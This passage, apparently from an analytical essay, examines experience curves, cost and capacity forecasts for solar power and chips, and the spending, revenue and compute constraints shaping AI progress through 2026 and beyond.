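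Suppose experience has no effect on cost, so *b* is zero. Cost falls by 5 per cent a year because of discoveries in other industries, demand would grow by 10 per cent a year at a constant price, and ε is 1. Production then grows by 15 per cent a year, and *f*/*q* is one third. The researcher would conclude that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 21 per cent, almost exactly Wright's figure. But a government that paid factories to produce more would not lower the cost.

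### How fast the forecasts go wrong

Someone who only wants to predict next year's price may not need to know which law is right. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a version of Moore's law on 53 technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and that later years do not undo the shock. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes (*m* is no longer the rate of decline) and projects it τ years ahead, the typical error is proportional to

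√(τ + τ²/*m*).

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With five years of data, the typical forecast error is about nine times as large 20 years ahead as one year ahead. With 16 years of data, it is between six and seven times as large.

In more than 6,000 trial forecasts, errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula implies, but they were larger than it implies at every range because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Longer records gave better forecasts, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast, which gives some support for damping long extrapolations.

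They also forecast the price of solar panels. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013. After adjusting for inflation, the price fell by a factor of about 2,330. Continuing the recent decline of about 10 per cent a year gives a median price of 15 cents in 2030, in 2013 dollars. Their formula gives about a two-in-three chance that the price will be between 5 and 42 cents, and a 5 per cent chance that it will not have fallen at all.

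This is better evidence for extrapolating without a causal explanation than the tests on sales and economic statistics, because it comes from technologies. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start could not have known which ones to drop. Nagy and colleagues, who used much the same database, also note that annual production rarely fell much, so the tests provide little evidence about what happens to costs when effort stalls.

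### American war production

To separate time from experience, researchers need production that does not grow exponentially and that changes for some reason other than price. American military production in the Second World War met both conditions. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders later levelled off and fell. The armed forces bought what they needed to fight, whether or not it had become cheaper. In March 1942 the War Production Board ranked speed of delivery first among its criteria for awarding contracts and did not include price.

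Lafond and colleagues used the war as a natural experiment, an event that changes one suspected cause while leaving others mostly alone. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour needed for each car kept falling. High current output therefore can't explain the continued savings, though accumulated experience or the passage of time could.

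They collected three datasets and estimated how much of the fall in each product's cost was associated with experience making it and how much with time.

| Data | Fall in cost per month | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
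| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

The calculation resembles growth accounting. In the labour data, experience grew by 20.1 per cent a month, and each 1 per cent increase in experience reduced labour by 0.217 per cent. Experience therefore accounted for 4.4 percentage points of the monthly fall in labour, and time for the other 2.2. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and time mattered "in roughly similar proportions". If the same were true of the earlier example, the $100 product would cost about $49 after 13 years of flat production.

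"Time" in these estimates means everything except experience with the product. A fall of 2.2 per cent a month is about 23 per cent a year, far more than factories normally achieve in peacetime, so other kinds of wartime effort probably contributed. Factories were installing new machinery, and government research was growing fast. Lafond and colleagues had no figures for research on each product, and leaving it out could have inflated the estimated effects of both experience and time.

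The split is also approximate, because it depends on a guess about how much experience manufacturers had before the war. Other plausible guesses raise the share due to time to as much as 70 per cent. Giving each branch of the War Department its own time trend made the effect of experience on contract prices disappear, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. Results also differed between products. An earlier study found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant stopped rising when production slowed, unlike at Ford. The average is therefore a poor guide to any single product, but it is still good evidence that a large increase in production can make costs fall faster.

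### The researchers behind Moore's law

Chip density had doubled about every two years for so long that its growth seemed to depend only on time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the research effort behind that growth. They added up the research spending of Intel, Samsung and more than two dozen other companies, then divided it by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could employ. That number was 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971, while density was still growing at about the same rate. Even on the narrowest count of spending, research effort had risen eightfold.

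Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that this should surprise nobody. After 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and there was no reason to expect the next doubling to need as few people as the first. That is a fair criticism of economists who treat exponential growth as the normal result of constant effort. It also strengthens the case that Moore's law did not come from the passage of time alone.

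A rough calculation suggests how much the extra researchers mattered. Suppose research becomes harder as chips become denser, following a power law that accounts for the whole eighteenfold rise. With effort fixed at its 1971 level, the growth rate of density after *t* years would have been

0.35/(1 + 0.067*t*).

By 2014 density growth would have fallen from 35 per cent a year to 9 per cent, and density would have doubled about ten times since 1971 instead of more than twenty. Moore's law therefore depended on rising spending. But research effort grew by only about 7 per cent a year, doubling once a decade, and a growing industry could pay for that out of its sales.

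Moore's law may also have been partly self-fulfilling. Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often treated the doubling of density as a target. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software at the same time, usually from different companies. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps of what everyone should prepare, and a company that expected its rivals to keep up with the roadmap had to fund enough research to keep up too. When a doubling became harder, companies spent more to reach it on time, which would help to explain why the trend was so steady.

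But setting a target does not make it achievable. Processor clock speeds had risen along with density for decades, and chip makers wanted that to continue. In the mid-2000s speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz because faster chips became too hot, so engineers put several processors on each chip instead. Density kept rising, but this became harder as the smallest features shrank to a few dozen atoms across. Intel said in 2015 that its doublings were taking closer to two and a half years, and its next generation of chips then arrived years late. Leading-edge factories also became so expensive that the number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from about two dozen in the early 2000s to three.

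### Solar power and the forecast plateau

The International Energy Agency (IEA) kept forecasting a plateau in solar power and was wrong by a wide margin. In 2009 it projected 244 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity worldwide in 2030, a figure the world passed in 2016. A more recent projection had additions averaging about 540 GW a year through 2035, according to the trade publication TaiyangNews, but the agency's own count for 2025 was already 605 GW (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026).

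The agency's main scenarios generally assumed that governments would carry out only the policies they had already adopted or announced. Like the Ebola projection, they were conditional forecasts, and the condition failed because governments kept adding support. From 2000, for example, Germany guaranteed the owners of new solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. The subsidies created a market large enough for manufacturers, increasingly in China, to build huge factories. As panels became cheaper, more people bought them and each panel needed less support. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the cost of building large solar plants had fallen for fifteen years in a row, which works out at about 13 per cent a year.

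Nordhaus's equations show how much this feedback can add. When production rises by 1 per cent, cost falls by *b* per cent, and the lower price raises sales by a further *b*ε per cent. That increase lowers the cost again, and so on, so the feedback multiplies growth in demand from subsidies by 1/(1 − *b*ε). If *b* is 0.32 and ε is 2, *b*ε is 0.64 and the growth is nearly tripled. A forecaster who ignored the feedback would badly underestimate what a subsidy could do. But *b*ε works much like a reproduction number. If it is below one, falling costs can amplify growth that comes from other sources but can't sustain exponential growth on their own.

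Outside support changed in mid-2025, when China stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar plants and made developers compete for contracts. Installations there dropped sharply after a rush to build, according to the trade publication Saur Energy. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) gives the latest estimates from the research company BloombergNEF, which expects China to install 243 GW in 2026, down 37 per cent from 383 GW in 2025. The IEA expects 547 GW worldwide, down 14 per cent from a revised 634 GW in 2025. That would be the first fall in more than a decade, according to Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026).

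pv magazine USA's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the IEA expected additions to slow slightly from 2026 to 2028 because of policy changes in China and the United States. The agency identified the main cause of the drop but underestimated its size. BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 GW of additions in August 2026, then cut its forecast to 556 GW.

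A fall of more than a third in the largest market suggests that demand still depended heavily on guaranteed prices, even after costs had fallen so far. The drop is only a rough measure of the old guarantees' effect, though. Developers hurried to finish projects before the rules changed, so they installed some panels in 2025 that they would otherwise have installed in 2026. Several large markets also have more solar power at midday than they can use, so some plants have to switch off and the rest earn less.

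Øvrebø reports that both organisations expect additions to recover, but only to 632 GW (IEA) or 658 GW (BloombergNEF) in 2030, close to the 2025 level. If so, total capacity will grow almost linearly instead of exponentially, like the second saver's balance once the deposits are fixed. PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026* puts total capacity at just over 3,000 GW at the start of 2026, three times its level four years earlier. Adding 600 GW a year would increase total capacity by 20 per cent in 2026 but only 11 per cent in 2030. The IEA's record is a reason to doubt another forecast of a plateau, though this time additions are already falling.

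### Looking for a change of pace

One way to test whether a trend depends on effort is to find a period when effort changed pace and check whether the trend did too. If effort slows and the trend continues at the same pace, time or some other cause is probably responsible, but if the trend slows in proportion, effort probably matters.

The solar slowdown shows how hard it can be to tell Wright's law from Moore's law. Suppose each doubling of capacity cuts the cost of panels by 20 per cent. While capacity was tripling every four years, cost would have fallen by more than 8 per cent a year. If capacity now takes five years to double, panels will be 20 per cent cheaper at the end of 2030 under Wright's law and 36 per cent cheaper under Moore's law, which continues the old rate. But Farmer and Lafond found that solar prices typically stray from their trend by about 15 per cent in a single year.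 Over five years, such shocks can easily push the price 40 per cent above the trend or nearly 30 per cent below it, which would hide the difference between the two laws. Some price changes are also unrelated to how efficiently factories make panels, such as the 35 per cent rise in the United States that Joule Post reports took place in three months before new import measures took effect.

Lafond and colleagues got round this by combining data on hundreds of wartime products, so that many of the random shocks cancelled out. With a single technology, the change in effort has to be large, last for years and have an outside cause. If investors cut their spending because progress has already slowed, the two will fall together even if spending had no effect on progress. A test in AI therefore needs a change in compute or spending that AI's own progress did not cause. It also has to allow for delay,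 because a new chip or model may depend on research that companies paid for several years earlier, and progress can stay on trend for a while after spending slows.

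## Who pays for AI computing power, and how long the spending can grow

The hypothetical AI industry tripled its spending every year until it reached a limit of 1 per cent of the world economy. Actual spending is already close to that limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output and 3 per cent of America's.

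### Money, chips and time

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The cost of a training run has grown 3.5-fold a year over the same period. Since 2023, the amount of calculation chips do per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured growth in compute.

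Epoch AI estimates that training runs have also become longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The 3.5-fold annual growth in training cost already includes this increase, because longer runs cost more. Spending per day of training has therefore grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year (3.5 divided by 1.4).

| | Growth factor per year | Logarithmic rate | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per day of training | 2.5 | 0.92 | 55% |
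| Length of the run | 1.4 | 0.34 | 20% |
| Calculation per dollar | 1.49 | 0.40 | 24% |
| Training compute | 5.2 | 1.65 | |

Spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth, nearly the same share as in the hypothetical industry. The split is approximate because the estimates cover different years. Epoch AI itself attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs.

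Runs can't keep getting longer. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a certain date, and must finish the run with the chips and methods it had at the start. If chips and methods together improve at a rate *g*, a run of length *L* is worth

*Le*^(−*gL*),

because starting earlier means starting with worse technology. This is largest when *L* is 1/*g*. With methods improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, *g* is ln 4.05, or 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. On current trends the leading runs will reach that length around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range for the date runs from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold unless companies increased their daily spending faster.

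The world's supply of AI chips has been growing more slowly than the largest training runs. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There were hints of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49, the yearly growth in computing power per dollar, implies that spending on chips has been rising by almost 70 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

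### Predictions that the money would run out

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, published "AI and Compute". They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown almost twelvefold a year. The hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on all computer hardware, so they thought spending was far from any absolute limit.

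That summer, Ryan Carey replied in a post for the research group AI Impacts that the limits were closer than this suggested. The cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold in little more than a year, while the price of computation took between 4 and 12 years to fall tenfold. Carey estimated that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years unless AI drastically reshaped the economy.

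Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, repeated the exercise in January 2022. If the 2018 trend had held, training the largest model at the end of 2021 would have cost about $450 million. If that cost then doubled every 3.4 months, it would exceed American GDP, about $23 trillion at the time, in less than four and a half years. They also showed that growth had slowed. GPT-3, released in 2020, used only about twice as much compute as the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas the trend implied several hundred times as much.

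Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the pace could not last. Training compute now grows fivefold a year instead of almost twelvefold. But a shortage of money can't explain why growth slowed between 2017 and 2020, since training GPT-3 cost only a few million dollars. Spending also kept rising afterwards. Training compute has increased roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, so "unsustainable" did not mean "about to stop". Capital spending on AI alone is now approaching the trillion dollars that Amodei and Hernandez gave for spending on all computer hardware.

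Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, points out in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* that sustaining exponential growth in inputs becomes "exponentially more challenging over time" and soon impossible. He calls this a tautology, but saw no sign of investment slowing when he wrote. If annual spending of $1 trillion grows by 70 per cent a year, it reaches $1.7 trillion, $2.9 trillion and $4.9 trillion in the next three years, and passes 10 per cent of today's world economy in a little over four years.

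### Whether scaling can reach 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how much electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and the delays in moving data between chips would limit training runs. It concluded that by 2030 a company could probably do a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Power and chips were the tightest limits. The main constraints on chips were the supply of high-bandwidth memory and the capacity for advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit.

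Two years later, training compute is growing slightly faster than the fourfold a year the study assumed. The largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in nine months, so the 2030 run would need about 21 million H100s, or 14 times the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a site would be large enough for the 2030 run in early 2029.

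The largest single sites are expected to grow more slowly than that. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with about 6 million under the seven-month doubling. If the size of the largest site keeps growing only at the rate implied by going from Colossus 2 to Hyperion, no single site will be large enough for the run until about the spring of 2030, and a nine-month run would then finish around the end of the year. A company could start sooner by dividing the run between several sites. The study's conclusion therefore still looks plausible, though a run at a single site would leave little time to spare.

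### The large companies' budgets

Most of the money has come from a few very large technology companies, often called hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their capital spending rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected in February. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and *The Epoch Brief* puts it at more than $1 trillion for 2027.

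Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle paid for the early part of the expansion out of profits from advertising, software and cloud computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that, as of June, their combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, if spending grows faster than their other businesses, they will have to draw on savings, borrow, sell shares or earn more from AI.

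### Power, memory and chips

For much of 2026, companies could not get all the compute they were willing to pay for. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting a processor had risen by about 30 per cent by May, whereas it should have fallen if money had been a tighter limit than supply. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the number of tokens (pieces of text) the world's chips could process was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

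Electricity is one cause of the shortage. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and takes around two years to build. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that there is a shortage of sites that already have a large power connection, permits, equipment and finished grid-connection work. Land itself is rarely the difficulty. Anthropic and its data-centre partner Fluidstack have used five projects with different developers, partly to build in parallel instead of waiting for one company to prepare every site.

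High-bandwidth memory made up 63 per cent of the cost of AI chips' components by May 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. When a component is scarce, its price can rise faster than its supply, so companies may spend much more without getting proportionately more compute. Packaging also limits supply, because data centres can't use processors and memory until they are joined, and new packaging lines take time to build.

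These shortages slow the growth of compute but don't limit it permanently, because high prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. Manufacturers will build them only if they expect customers to keep buying long enough to repay the cost, so the physical limits depend partly on confidence in future AI revenue.

### How much of the world's compute the leading labs can take

Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow faster than the world's chip supply because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI raised its data-centre power from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Because its chips also improved, its compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025.

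If the two companies began with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and kept growing fourfold a year while the total tripled, their share would rise by a third each year and reach 80 per cent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as total supply. Continued fourfold growth would then require the whole industry's capital spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even with chips improving by 49 per cent a year. At that rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would grow to more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

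### Extrapolating Anthropic's revenue

Revenue would have to grow very quickly to support such spending, and Anthropic's has. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026, a 300-fold increase in about three years. Sceptics extended the curve to show how little it proved. Three more years of the same growth would bring the run rate to $9 trillion in 2029, and another three would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the present world economy, so the trend must break well before then.

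The other side's argument did not require growth to last that long. They argued that annual revenue of $1 trillion to $3 trillion, still growing strongly, would be hard to explain unless AI could do a large part of the world's office work, and that each further year of fast growth would make that explanation more likely. The sceptics replied that this argument assumes the growth will happen and then uses it as evidence of what AI can do. They noted that investors and financial analysts, who study causes in detail, expected far less, and that a leaked projection from Anthropic put revenue at about $150 billion in 2029. One sceptic offered to bet that the run rate would not reach $125 billion by the end of 2026, or $200 billion by 1 June 2027.

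Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reached about $81 billion by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The accuracy of an extrapolation depended on which past period the forecaster chose. Continuing the three-year trend from $30 billion at the end of March gives about $91 billion, which is 12 per cent too high. Continuing the pace of the first quarter alone, when the run rate more than tripled, gives about $500 billion. In February Epoch AI extrapolated the revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI and said Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year, though it called the method "aggressive", and by August Anthropic was well ahead.

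Growth has since slowed. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives a reported run rate of $65 billion at the end of July. It reached $81 billion three months later, a pace of about 2.4-fold a year. To reach $125 billion by the end of December, revenue would have to grow by more than half in two months, so the sceptic will probably win the first bet. The second bet needs growth of about 4.7-fold a year, almost double the recent pace. But even at the recent pace, Anthropic would pass $150 billion in the summer of 2027, two years ahead of its leaked projection. Extrapolating the fastest quarter failed badly, and apparently so did assuming that growth would soon return to normal.

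You and Bye explain why the revenue might rise in bursts. When a model becomes useful enough, as coding agents seem to have done in late 2025, customers adopt it over the next few years. Growth then slows as the market fills, unless better models keep opening new uses, each of which brings its own wave of customers. You and Bye also combine the two companies' revenue so that customers moving from one to the other don't count as growth. The combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

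Both companies may soon have less room to raise prices. Price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports that Anthropic also warns in its share-offering documents that growth may slow sharply.

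### What the compute costs and what it earns

OpenAI still depends heavily on investors. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Even a full year of revenue at August's annual rate of just over $40 billion would probably not have covered that bill, let alone salaries. Investors made up the difference. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a funding round that valued it at $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

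Anthropic has come much closer to covering its costs from revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for each dollar spent on compute rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. An S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Tully also found that Anthropic's operations produced $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. The company still reported a huge loss, because accounting rules made it record a large charge as its convertible notes rose in value.

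The third-quarter results were weaker. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures from the amended filing.

| 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute costs | $5.6 billion | nearly $10 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

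The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.70 because Anthropic rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than renting under long contracts. Anthropic expects to replace this short-notice compute with cheaper long-term capacity, so part of the fall may be temporary.

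Whether Anthropic can pay for more compute out of its own sales depends on how fast it wants to grow. Its compute spending has been rising about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, or 41 per cent a quarter. The next quarterly increase at that rate would cost about $4.1 billion. An adjusted margin of 15 per cent on $17 billion of sales is about $2.5 billion, which would cover 60 per cent of the increase. A margin of 24 per cent would have covered all of it, provided that new compute continued to bring in $1.70 of sales per dollar spent.

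But this calculation leaves out the owners of the equipment. Anthropic rents most of its compute, so the owners have to pay for chips and buildings years before its rent covers the cost. In return, Anthropic has committed to future payments. EconoTimes reports commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The amount due by then averages more than $100 billion a year, well above Anthropic's present run rate, so the company is counting on its revenue to keep growing. The seven largest contracts in the original filing were together worth $630 billion, and Tully found that 70 per cent of that value was non-cancellable.

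### Lenders, shareholders and guarantors

Investors have so far been willing to wait. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed selling 825 million shares to the public at $70 to $78 each. Two days later, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press.

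Lenders have also financed computing power that Anthropic has promised to pay for. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for computing systems and data centres that Anthropic will use, much of it arranged before its revenue surged in 2026. The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom covers most of the loss that remains on $30 billion of the debt after any sale of the equipment. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such guarantee and are repaid last. They charge 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the guaranteed debt.

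Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The deals are good evidence that lenders had plenty of money for AI in early 2026, but weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic itself, since Broadcom guaranteed all but 13 per cent of the debt for chips. Google similarly covers part of the data-centre lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Broadcom and Google both profit when more of these chips go into use, so a fall in demand that hurt Anthropic would also hurt them.

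### When the industry could pay for itself

For the industry as a whole, returns still look too small to sustain the spending. You and Bye cite an estimate from the research newsletter Exponential View that all generative AI brings in almost $200 billion a year. If capital spending has reached $1 trillion after growing by 70 per cent a year, and a fifth of the equipment wears out annually, the equipment in use is worth about

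$1 trillion/(0.53 + 0.20) = $1.4 trillion,

where 0.53 is the logarithmic growth rate. Each dollar of it then brings in less than 15 cents a year, even before electricity and salaries. Simply replacing worn-out equipment takes 20 cents, so AI equipment's reproduction number is at most about 0.7. To pay for growth of 70 per cent a year as well, each dollar of equipment would have to earn 73 cents after other costs.

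This estimate is rough and probably too pessimistic. Some of the chips are used to choose advertisements and videos, whose revenue does not count as generative AI revenue, and buildings last longer than five years. Returns are also rising. If revenue triples each year while the stock of equipment grows by 70 per cent, and half of revenue goes on other costs, AI revenue could pay for replacements in less than two years. It would take about four years to pay for continued growth of 70 per cent, and revenue would by then have to be about $17 trillion a year, or 15 per cent of today's world economy. Even with no other costs, it would take nearly three years and revenue of about $4.5 trillion a year. The industry could therefore stop needing outside money fairly soon if it grew slowly, but to keep growing at its present pace without it, its revenue would have to equal a large share of the economy.

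### What a fall in funding would look like

If investors lost confidence, the effects would probably appear first in prices and contracts. Rents for chips would fall, and lenders would demand more than 8.5 per cent for debt without a guarantee. AI companies would end the commitments they could cancel quickly. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference. The large companies would then cut their capital budgets, and chip orders would shrink after that.

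Long contracts would delay the effect on Anthropic's own compute but increase the losses, because Anthropic would still owe rent on capacity it no longer needed. If it defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and another company might then use the same chips at a lower price. Lenders and guarantors could lose billions of dollars while the world's supply of compute stayed about the same.

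Computing power would also keep growing for years after spending levelled off. Suppose capital spending stayed at $1 trillion a year. The $1.4 trillion of equipment would still grow by about 48 per cent in the first year, 26 per cent in the second and 9 per cent in the fifth, as wear offset more of the new purchases. New chips would also do more calculation per dollar. For the first year or so, someone looking only at total compute might not notice that spending had stopped rising.

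## How AI capability responds to computing power

If compute grows more slowly, AI progress could slow for two reasons. Companies would train their models on less compute than they otherwise would have, and researchers would have less for the experiments that lead to better methods. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) put both effects into a small mathematical model and concluded that if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon will halve too.

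### From compute to time horizon

In the model, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by *A*, the gain from algorithmic progress:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Doubling *A* gives a company the same improvement as doubling its training compute.

To describe how *A* grows, Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

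d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β)*E*^λ.

Here *E* is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out new methods. The constant λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how much harder improvements become as methods get better. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. This ratio falls when *A* grows faster than λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, and rises when *A* grows more slowly than that. The growth rate of *A* therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, within months when compute is growing as fast as it has been.

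Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate *g*, the time horizon grows at the rate

*g*<sub>Y</sub> = γ(1 + λ/β)*g*.

The time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. That makes *F* a power law, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

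Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. Compute has to grow about 3.8-fold a year for the time horizon to double every seven months. If compute only doubled each year, the time horizon would double about every 14 months.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model predicts that when methods stay the same, the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Better methods should raise the line without changing its slope. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues needed AI models that differed in compute but not in methods. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained in nearly the same way.

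They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and also estimated time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They fitted a single slope to the resulting 30 data points, but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained about 91 per cent of the remaining variation (*R*² = 0.906).

The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was less than the efficient amount for the largest model. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have trained a model equally good at predicting text. The *R*² rose to 0.949, but some flattening remained.

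The fit covers about a 10,000-fold range of compute, which is good support for a power law, but it comes from only two model families. Both date from a time when even leading models had time horizons of minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty, so a small gain in ability could produce a large jump in time horizon within that range. The same slope may not hold for tasks that take days.

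The test also leaves out half of the model, because comparing AI systems built with the same methods can show what training compute does, but not whether more compute for experiments leads to better methods.

### Projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's compute since 2018 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then extended it to 2030 using the company's spending forecasts, reported by The Information. On those forecasts, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They project that AI will complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the time horizon stays on its old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

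The delay is longer at 80 per cent reliability because the time horizon at that level is several times shorter, so more of the growth needed to reach a given milestone comes after 2028. More distant milestones are delayed longer for the same reason. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, slower growth in compute causes even longer delays. In a version of the model that allows for the flattening, one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

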